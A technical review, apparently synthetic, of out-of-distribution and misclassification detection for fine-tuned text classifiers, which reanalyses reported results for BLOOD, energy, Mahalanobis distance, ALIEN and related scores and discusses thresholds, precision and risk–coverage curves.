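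Jelenić and colleagues did not test whether the difference between BLOOD and energy is statistically significant, but their standard deviations allow a rough check. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of two scores over five independent runs, the gap between their means has a standard error of √((s₁² + s₂²)/5). For ELECTRA on BigPatent, the standard deviations are 1.4 and 1.8, so the standard error is 1.0 points. The gap is 12.1 points, or about 12 standard errors, whereas a gap of about 2.3 standard errors corresponds to p = 0.05 in a two-sided t-test.

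| Model | BLOOD_L clearly ahead of energy | Too close to call | Energy clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | None | SST-2, subjectivity, TREC, BigPatent, Amazon, film genres | AG News, 20 Newsgroups |
| ELECTRA | SST-2, TREC, BigPatent, film genres | Subjectivity, AG News, Amazon, 20 Newsgroups | None |

On BigPatent with RoBERTa, BLOOD_L's lead is borderline significant, at almost 2.3 standard errors. On SST-2 with RoBERTa, BLOOD_L varies so much between seeds that the difference is far from significant. The abstract's claim is therefore well supported for ELECTRA but not for RoBERTa, where energy is the better choice on average and takes much less compute.

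The other measures show a similar pattern. Jelenić and colleagues report FPR95 with ID as the positive class, so a lower value means that the detector accepts fewer news sentences as ID. Averaging their results gives 59% on RoBERTa and 50% on ELECTRA for BLOOD_L, 57% and 59% for energy, and 32% and 43% for the Mahalanobis distance. Although BLOOD_L has a good average AUROC on ELECTRA, it still accepts half of the news sentences on average.

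#### Harder tasks

Jelenić and colleagues also argue that BLOOD's advantage grows with task complexity. As evidence, they report that BLOOD_M's lead over MSP correlates with their complexity measure across the eight tasks, with a correlation of 0.79 for RoBERTa and 0.73 for ELECTRA.

Much of this correlation may come from MSP. The same calculation for energy's lead over MSP gives 0.87 and 0.72. MSP does poorly when a classifier is unsure about many ID texts, as on BigPatent, so a score that is less affected by this will appear to gain on complex tasks. With energy as the baseline, BLOOD_M's correlation on RoBERTa falls to 0.67, which is no longer significant with eight tasks. The remaining correlation is due largely to SST-2, subjectivity and TREC, where BLOOD_M is more than 20 points behind energy.

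### ASH and ReAct against energy

Plain energy is the natural baseline for ASH-S and ReAct, which compute energy from edited activations.

ASH-S has a higher AUROC than energy in only 2 of the 16 task-model combinations, both on the subjectivity task, by 3.5 and 4.7 points. Its mean AUROC is lower than energy's by 3.1 points on RoBERTa and 4.4 on ELECTRA. On TREC, where energy is nearly perfect, ASH-S is six or seven points lower.

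ReAct scores higher than energy in 10 of the 16 task-model pairs, but never by more than 0.9 points, while its losses reach 2.5 points. Its mean is therefore slightly lower on both models, so which method looks better depends on whether one counts wins or compares averages.

ReAct beats energy in 10 of 12 combinations of task and model when the task has more than two classes. It loses all four on the two-class tasks, SST-2 and subjectivity, and four of six on two-class versions that Jelenić and colleagues made of other tasks. All ten wins on the multi-class tasks are smaller than energy's standard deviation across seeds. A comparison paired by seed might still show that they are real, but the paper gives no seed-by-seed results, and no standard deviations for ASH-S or ReAct. Since ReAct also needs training activations to set its cap, these results give little reason to prefer it to energy.

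Jelenić and colleagues added both methods after their first preprint of October 2023. This changed the best black-box or white-box score in only one row, subjectivity with RoBERTa, where ASH-S replaced energy.

### Checking values that should agree

On a two-class task, MSP and entropy must have the same AUROC. In the main results they do, to two decimals:

| Task and model | MSP | Entropy | Temperature-scaled MSP |
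|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 71.69 | 71.69 | 71.64 |
| Subjectivity, RoBERTa | 74.55 | 74.55 | 74.41 |
| SST-2, ELECTRA | 73.84 | 73.84 | 73.58 |
| Subjectivity, ELECTRA | 78.17 | 78.17 | 78.20 |

#### Shifted headings

The same check shows that headings are misplaced in the appendix table of AUROCs with standard deviations. The two columns that agree on SST-2 and subjectivity are headed "ENT" (entropy) and "EGY" (energy), which have no reason to be equal. The check doesn't show which of the two columns is really MSP, but comparing the tasks with more than two classes against the main results does.

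A reader who trusted the appendix headings would take MSP's score for RoBERTa on BigPatent to be 85.8% instead of the correct 70.2%, and BLOOD_L's lead over MSP to be 3.7 points instead of 19.4.

The appendix table for AUPR-IN has the same shift. The FPR95 table and the results for the two-class versions pass the check. Both preprint versions, from October 2023 and March 2024, contain the error, so it is worth running the check on the published ICLR paper's appendix before quoting the paper's standard deviations.

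ELECTRA's FPR95 values appear to contain a second error. The gradient norm is usually close to MSP, but it scores 85.3% on the Amazon task, where MSP scores 64.3%, and 65.2% on film genres, where MSP scores 82.9%. Swapping the two gradient norm values would bring both within three points of MSP, so they are probably in the wrong rows.

#### Small differences after temperature scaling

Dividing the logits by a temperature can't change the ranking of texts on a two-class task, yet the AUROCs for temperature scaling in the table differ from MSP's by 0.03 to 0.26 points. Jelenić and colleagues do not explain the difference.

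For RoBERTa on SST-2, AUPR-IN falls from 71.5% to 66.9% after temperature scaling, although AUROC and FPR95 barely move. AUPR-IN depends on the mix of ID and OOD texts, so this drop suggests that the scaled version was tested on fewer ID texts.

The size of the drop in precision gives a rough estimate of how many ID texts were missing. A precision of 71.5% corresponds to 2.51 accepted ID texts for every accepted OOD text, and 66.9% to 2.02, or 81% as many. The same calculation gives between 80% and 84% in all ten two-class combinations, including the two-class versions of other tasks. We would expect this if the researchers set aside about a fifth of the ID test texts to fit the temperature and tested on the rest. A slightly different set of ID texts would also explain the small differences in AUROC.

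This is an inference from the numbers and could be checked against the published code. If it is right, temperature scaling's AUROCs are still fair to compare with the others, but its AUPR-IN values are too low.

### Reducing three tasks to two classes

Jelenić and colleagues made two-class versions of three tasks by keeping only "human necessities" and "physics" from BigPatent, groceries and baby products from the Amazon reviews, and drama and documentary from the film genres. The classifiers became much more accurate, with RoBERTa's F1 on BigPatent, for example, rising from 64% to 94%. The OOD texts still came from the same news corpus. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC with all classes and then with two.

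| Task and model | MSP | Energy | BLOOD_L | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigPatent, RoBERTa | 70.2 → 89.7 | 85.8 → 88.2 | 89.5 → 79.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Amazon, RoBERTa | 89.1 → 93.3 | 92.4 → 94.3 | 93.2 → 88.2 | 98.4 → 99.0 |
| Film genres, RoBERTa | 75.0 → 78.1 | 86.5 → 85.4 | 85.2 → 84.8 | 95.1 → 97.5 |
| BigPatent, ELECTRA | 78.6 → 93.2 | 84.6 → 92.5 | 96.7 → 71.7 | 98.3 → 98.8 |
| Amazon, ELECTRA | 87.7 → 96.2 | 90.6 → 93.8 | 91.7 → 90.7 | 95.5 → 93.2 |
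| Film genres, ELECTRA | 73.8 → 88.0 | 80.4 → 85.1 | 90.6 → 91.4 | 93.0 → 98.3 |

MSP rises in every row. BLOOD_L falls in five, but only its falls for both models on BigPatent and for RoBERTa on Amazon are large compared with the variation between seeds. The largest fall is for ELECTRA on BigPatent, where BLOOD_L goes from 18 points above MSP to more than 21 below it. Its standard deviation there is 16 points, so a single training run could give a much higher or lower result.

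These results also limit the case for BLOOD on ELECTRA. BLOOD_L beat energy on every ELECTRA task when all classes were included, but with two classes it lost to energy on two of the three tasks.

#### Why MSP improves

According to Jelenić and colleagues, BLOOD declines because the OOD region is not sharpened, and MSP rises because ambiguity drops. For example, a patent for an electronic sensor could belong under "physics" or "electricity", so a nine-class classifier may be unsure about it. Removing "electricity" leaves only one plausible label.

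They support this with data cartography, which records how the model handles each text across the training epochs, including the average probability of the correct label, how much that probability varies, and how often the prediction is right. Texts with highly variable probabilities count as ambiguous, and the two-class test sets contain fewer of them.

Ambiguity probably explains only part of MSP's weakness on BigPatent. With RoBERTa on the original nine-class task, temperature scaling alone raises MSP's AUROC from 70.2% to 86.0%. That is a gain of 16 points, compared with 20 from removing seven classes. Temperature scaling doesn't remove any ambiguous texts; it changes how much the lower logits contribute to the ranking. With ELECTRA, it gains 6 points, compared with 15 from removing the classes. Much of MSP's weakness therefore seems to come from how the softmax combines nine logits at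 T = 1.

#### Energy and the number of classes

Baran and colleagues' benchmark left open whether energy's lead over MSP depends on the kind of shift or on the number of classes. These results help with that question because the OOD source stays the same while the number of classes changes. With that change, energy's lead shrinks in all six rows and becomes a deficit in four of them. For RoBERTa on BigPatent, a lead of 15.7 points turns into a deficit of 1.5.

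Across the whole experiment, energy beats MSP in all 12 combinations with more than two classes, but in only 3 of the 10 with two. This suggests that the number of classes itself matters, although removing classes also reduced the training data and made the tasks easier, which could explain part of the difference. The pattern is consistent with how the scores are defined, since with two classes they differ only in that energy also depends on the average logit.

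### Questions to ask of any results table

1. Which methods had the same access to the model and data? Compare those first. A method that needs the training set can win the table and still be useless to someone who only has the weights.
2. What do the significance marks refer to? Find the strongest baseline with the same access and estimate the gap to it in standard errors.
3. How many versions of the new method are there? Count the wins of one version, preferably one the researchers chose before the test.
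4. Do a few rows determine the average? Recompute it without the two most extreme tasks, and compare the result with the number of wins.
5. How large is the spread across seeds? If the standard deviation is several times the gap, more seeds could reverse the order.
6. Do numbers that should agree actually agree? On two-class tasks, compare MSP with entropy. Then check that the values in the appendix match the main results.
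7. Do all rows use the same OOD texts? If so, the table measures how well each score detects that one source. BLOOD_L reaches 82.5% with ELECTRA when it separates newsgroup posts from news sentences, but only 62.5% when the OOD posts come from other newsgroups.

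## Setting a threshold and detecting wrong predictions

AUROC compares rankings, but a deployed system has to decide whether to act on each predicted label or send the text to a person. This takes a threshold. OOD texts are rarely available in advance, so the usual approach is to fix the rate of false alarms on ID text:

1. Set aside ID texts that the classifier did not train on, and compute their scores.
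2. Sort the scores and choose the value that 5% of them exceed as the threshold.
3. Check on a second set of ID texts that about 5% score above it.
4. Apply the same threshold to every OOD test set and record the share of texts it catches.

Training texts are a poor choice for step 1. The classifier is usually more confident about them than about new ID texts, so the threshold comes out too low and causes more than 5% false alarms. The false alarm rate on new ID text has a standard error of about 0.7 points if the threshold is set with the 872 validation sentences of SST-2, and 2.2 points if it is set with only 100 sentences. Each retrained classifier also needs its own threshold, because the average of scores such as energy can change between training runs.

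### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector flags 60% of OOD texts and 5% of ID texts. If 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are OOD, it flags 60 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 ID texts, so 60 of its 555 flags are correct, a precision of 11%. On a test set with equal numbers of OOD and ID texts, the same detector has a precision of 92%.

| Share of OOD texts | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
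|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 500 | 1% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 57% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 250 | 92% |

The calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that a flagged text is OOD are the odds before flagging times the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate. Here that ratio is 60/5 = 12, so the odds are 12 × 1/99 = 0.12, or about one correct flag for every eight false ones. For half the flags to be correct at 1% OOD, the detector would have to catch the same 60% with a false alarm rate of 0.6%.

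The total number of flags can also reveal a change in the incoming texts. A rise from 555 to 1,050 would suggest that the OOD share has grown from 1% to 10%, if the detector still catches 60% of the OOD texts.

A false flag can still be useful. The classifier may have given a flagged film review the wrong label, which the reviewer can then correct. Whether that counts as a success depends on what the score is for.

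### Three aims with one formula

Researchers use the AUROC formula for different aims by changing what counts as positive:

- In OOD detection, the positives are OOD texts, whether or not their labels are right.
- In misclassification detection, the positives are wrong predictions, usually on ID texts only.
- In abstention, the positives are all predictions that the system should withhold. These include errors on ID text and any label for a text that fits none of the classes.

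The table shows the score that each aim calls for on four texts given to a film-review classifier.

| Text | OOD detection | Misclassification detection | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film review, right label | Low | Low | Low |
| Mixed film review, wrong label | Low | High | High |
| Restaurant review, right label | High | Usually not tested | Low |
| Patent abstract | High | Usually not tested | High |

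Jelenić and colleagues' film-review classifiers labelled Yelp reviews confidently and mostly correctly. A low uncertainty score for a restaurant review is therefore a mistake in OOD detection but appropriate for abstention, since the predicted label is usually correct.

### Risk and coverage

A risk–coverage curve plots risk, the share of kept predictions that are wrong, against coverage, the share of all predictions that the system keeps. If five predictions, ordered from least to most uncertain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, keeping the first two gives 40% coverage and 0% risk, and keeping all five gives 100% coverage and 40% risk.

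| Predictions kept | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% |

The average of the five risks, 19.7%, serves as the area under the curve, and lower is better. A perfect uncertainty score would put both errors last and average 13%. A random order would average 40%, the classifier's error rate. The AUROC of this order is 83%, because there are six ways to pair a wrong prediction with a right one, and the wrong prediction has the higher score in five of them.

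Unlike AUROC, the area depends heavily on the classifier's accuracy. A classifier with 5% errors and a useless score has an area of about 5%, which looks much better than 19.7%. The raw area is therefore only suitable for comparing scores on the same predictions. A normalised version assigns 0 to a random order and 1 to a perfect one, which gives (40 − 19.7)/(40 − 13) = 0.75 in the example.

### Finding wrong predictions with ELECTRA

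*Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) tested ELECTRA and DeBERTa, another pretrained transformer, on three two-class tasks: MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and SST-2 with a tenth of its training data. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve for ELECTRA, averaged over six seeds. Each area is a sum of risks rather than an average, so values can be compared only within a column.

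| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 14.4 | 14.0 | 43.0 |
| Ensemble | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 |
| Mahalanobis, spectral normalisation | 13.4 | 11.8 | 40.1 |

Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix in the classification head by its largest singular value during training. This limits how much the layer can stretch distances between texts. Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind this method does not hold for transformers in general.

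The plain Mahalanobis distance beats MSP on all three tasks. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors on MRPC and SST-2 and almost five on CoLA, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This advantage does not carry over to named entity recognition, where the model labels each word as part of a name or not. For single tokens in that task, the Mahalanobis distance does worse than MSP, with an area of 10.3 compared with 6.1.

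The researchers also calculated how much human review would improve accuracy. On MRPC, ELECTRA's accuracy was 88.4%. If Monte Carlo dropout, combined with a training penalty on confident errors, selected the 20% most uncertain texts and people labelled them correctly, overall accuracy would rise to 96.0%. Labelling a random 20% would raise it to only 90.7%, so selecting texts by uncertainty adds 5.3 points. The reviewers would find about two thirds of the errors by checking a fifth of the texts.

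### ALIEN: training a score on the classifier's errors

Entropy is not trained to predict errors. ALIEN, the method of Zabolotnyi and colleagues, starts from entropy and adjusts it for this purpose:

1. Freeze the fine-tuned classifier and make a copy of its classification head.
2. Run labelled texts through the classifier and mark each prediction as right (0) or wrong (1).
3. Train the copy so that the entropy of its probabilities, divided by log C, approaches 1 for wrong predictions and 0 for right ones.
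4. Use the copy's entropy as the score, and keep the original head for the labels.

The training loss has three parts. The first is a cross-entropy term that compares the copy's scaled entropy with the 0 or 1 from step 2. The second penalises squared differences from the original entropy, and the third penalises squared changes in the weights. The two penalties help prevent overfitting, since a head often has more weights than there are labelled texts. ALIEN is an open-box method because it uses these labels.

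Zabolotnyi and colleagues compared 13 methods on seven datasets and five models: RoBERTa, ELECTRA and three larger language models. They fine-tuned all five with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for separating the two smaller models' wrong predictions from their right ones.

| Dataset (classes) | RoBERTa, entropy | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | RoBERTa, ALIEN | ELECTRA, entropy | ELECTRA, Mahalanobis | ELECTRA, ALIEN |
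|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (2) | 79.3 | 73.6 | 80.5 | 77.3 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| IMDb (2) | 83.0 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 83.5 | 86.1 |
| ToxiGen, toxic text (2) | 74.9 | 57.7 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 74.8 |
| Yelp (3) | 83.3 | 79.5 | 84.2 | 84.5 | 74.0 | 85.6 |
| SST-5 (5) | 60.4 | 56.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 56.5 | 62.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 84.9 | 79.5 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 74.1 | 85.7 |
| GoEmotions (27) | 63.2 | 51.8 | 66.7 | 64.9 | 56.6 | 68.1 |
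| *Mean (arithmetic)* | *75.6* | *68.9* | *77.4* | *76.2* | *71.4* | *77.4* |

ALIEN has the highest AUROC in 32 of the 35 combinations of dataset and model, including one tie. Its average rank is 1.2, compared with 3.2 for entropy, 3.3 for MSP and 9.1 for the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers suggest that the small training sets hurt methods with more parameters to fit, such as distances and trained probes.

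ALIEN consistently beats entropy, but only by 1.8 points on average for RoBERTa and 1.2 for ELECTRA. The researchers chose ALIEN's settings from a grid of 27 combinations, whereas entropy has nothing to tune. The bootstrap spreads don't show how much of the lead would survive retraining. ALIEN adds well under a millisecond per batch, so the gain takes little extra compute once the labelled texts are available.

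The weak results for the Mahalanobis distance seem to contradict the 2022 study. However, both studies found that the distance beats the score based on the classifier's probabilities for ELECTRA on CoLA, the combination they share. They trained their models differently and used mostly different datasets, so their results don't show how the scores rank independently of these choices.

#### MSP and entropy again

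On a two-class task, MSP and entropy should have the same AUROC for detecting errors too. In the ALIEN results they differ in several two-class cases, and entropy has the higher AUROC in each. The clearest case is RoBERTa on IMDb, with 81.8% for MSP and 83.0% for entropy. Rounding could explain this, because when the larger probability rounds to 1, a very small second probability no longer affects MSP but still contributes to the entropy.

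*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) contains a much larger mismatch. When predicting from hospital notes whether a patient would die, the normalised risk–coverage area was 0.38 for MSP and −0.27 for entropy, and these values cannot both come from the same pair of probabilities.

### Abstention under noise and domain shift

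*To Predict or Not to Predict?* also tested abstention with multilingual BERT on sentence complexity, and found that no uncertainty score was clearly best. When the test sentences came from the same collection as the training data, abstaining on the 10% with the lowest MSP raised macro F1 (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) from 0.81 to 0.85.

On sentences from Wikipedia and from Vikidia, an encyclopedia for children, the classifier's macro F1 was only 0.68, and the gains from abstaining were smaller and less stable. Distance scores sometimes made the result worse, even though they might be expected to help when the source changes. Detecting that all the sentences come from a new source does not show which ones the classifier will get wrong.

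The study also checked how well quality measures agree, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. AUROC correlated well with the normalised risk–coverage area, at 0.57 to 0.80 across five languages. Its correlation with macro F1 after rejecting 5% of the predictions was only 0.01 to 0.34. A team that can review only 5% of its texts should therefore measure the gain in macro F1 at 5% directly.

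In the medical study, the best score depended on the dataset. On outpatient records, the Mahalanobis distance had a normalised area of −0.06, slightly worse than a random order, while MSP reached 0.40. The distance was the best of 17 methods on two small datasets for detecting anxiety, but its values were only 0.11, with standard deviations above 0.15. On the outpatient records, a hybrid of a distance and the classifier's confidence raised accuracy by 15% when it rejected the 40% most uncertain cases.

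### Why a score can lead at one aim and trail at another

In Jelenić and colleagues' OOD tests, the Mahalanobis distance scored an average of 13 points higher than entropy on RoBERTa and 9 points higher on ELECTRA. In the ALIEN study's tests on wrong predictions, it scored an average of 7 points lower than entropy on RoBERTa and 5 points lower on ELECTRA. The two studies differ in datasets and training, but how the scores work could plausibly explain the reversal.

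Many errors on ID text occur near the boundary between two classes. Suppose the squared Mahalanobis distance between two class means is 36 and a review lies exactly halfway between them. Along the line joining the means, its squared distance to either one is 9, compared with an average of 1 for ID texts. The other 767 directions add about 767 to the squared distance, with a standard deviation of 39. The extra 8 is small compared with this variation, so the distance is a poor measure of the review's ambiguity. Entropy, however, is at its maximum there if the classifier's boundary runs through the same point, because the two logits are equal.

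The patent abstract may instead have a large distance and a low entropy. Vazhentsev and colleagues say that OOD detection needs only epistemic uncertainty, while finding errors also needs aleatoric uncertainty.

The best score for abstention depends on the mix of ID and OOD texts. If 1% of 10,000 texts are OOD and the classifier gets 10% of the ID texts wrong, it makes 990 errors on ID texts and at most 100 on OOD texts, so entropy is probably the better choice. If 20% of the texts are OOD and fit none of the classes, they outnumber the ID errors by 2,000 to 800, and a distance score becomes more useful. A system can also use both scores with separate thresholds. If each threshold flags 2.5% of ID texts, the combined false alarm rate is at most 5%.

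### The argument that these scores answer the wrong questions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that choosing a different score would not fix the mismatch. Uncertainty scores measure whether a model is unsure which known label to assign, and distance scores measure whether an input's features are far from the training features, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. Training a classifier to separate cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may label a dog as a truck with high confidence.

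The evidence comes mostly from images. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%. For larger networks, the researchers estimated the best result any feature-based score could achieve by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, and even this classifier made errors on difficult OOD sets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate the features better.

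When the researchers used OOD data to select the most informative principal components, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the components that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them required knowing in advance what the OOD inputs would be.

The same problem affects density estimation. In the paper's example, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the ID density assigns −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Ranking by this density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking by the value gives 92.1%, the best possible result, but choosing that ranking requires knowing that OOD values tend to be higher. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites proofs that OOD detection is not learnable in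 general without assumptions that relate ID and OOD data.

The paper extends the argument to ensembles and Bayesian methods, on the grounds that unlimited ID data would make the model's parameters certain and eliminate epistemic uncertainty, yet OOD inputs would still exist. This holds for the small linear model in its experiment but is less convincing for a large neural network. ID data determine a network's predictions only on ID inputs, so networks that give the same predictions for every film review could still give different ones for patents.

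#### The test on language

For text, the researchers used BART, another pretrained transformer, fine-tuned on Multi-NLI. Each example in this dataset is a pair of sentences, labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the percentage of OOD texts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID texts.

| OOD texts | MSP | Maximum logit | Entropy | Energy |
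|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 95.6 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| QNLI | 82.6 | 88.4 | 82.7 | 88.3 |

The paper's main text puts the QNLI values above 92%, but its own table does not support that figure.

A random score would accept 95% of the OOD texts, so the SNLI results are at chance. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs mainly in taking its sentences from image captions. A classifier may label many of them correctly, and a system that abstains only on errors should then accept those. QNLI is stronger evidence for the paper's argument because the three labels do not fit its task, which is to decide whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question. The scores still catch only 12% to 17% of these texts. The test on language did not include distance scores.

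### When an imperfect score is a useful filter

By this argument, no score of this kind can guarantee detection. A filter only needs to flag texts that are more likely to need review than the rest. In the earlier example, 11% of the flagged texts were OOD, compared with 1% of all texts. By this standard, the paper's results are mixed. Across 14 image models and three OOD sets, MSP flagged an average of 33.5% of OOD images at a false alarm rate of 5%, so an OOD image was 6.7 times as likely to be flagged as an ID image. The ratio was 3.5 on QNLI and below 1 on SNLI.

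The objection is much weaker for abstention, because the user wants to know something close to whether the model is unsure of the label. The results on MRPC and the outpatient records support using uncertainty scores to filter out errors, but they do not show that the same scores would flag a patent abstract as out-of-distribution.

To show that a score works as a filter for OOD text, a study would have to set the threshold on ID texts and then test it on several OOD sources that were not used in any earlier choice. The lowest share of OOD texts caught on any one source is more informative than the average, because a good average can hide a source on which the score does no better than chance. The score should also detect OOD text better than both text length and a small trained classifier.

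A trial on incoming texts would give the most convincing evidence. Reviewers would check the flagged texts and a random sample of the unflagged ones to find out what the detector missed. This takes many labels. In the example with 1% OOD, 40 of the 9,445 unflagged texts are OOD, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about four.
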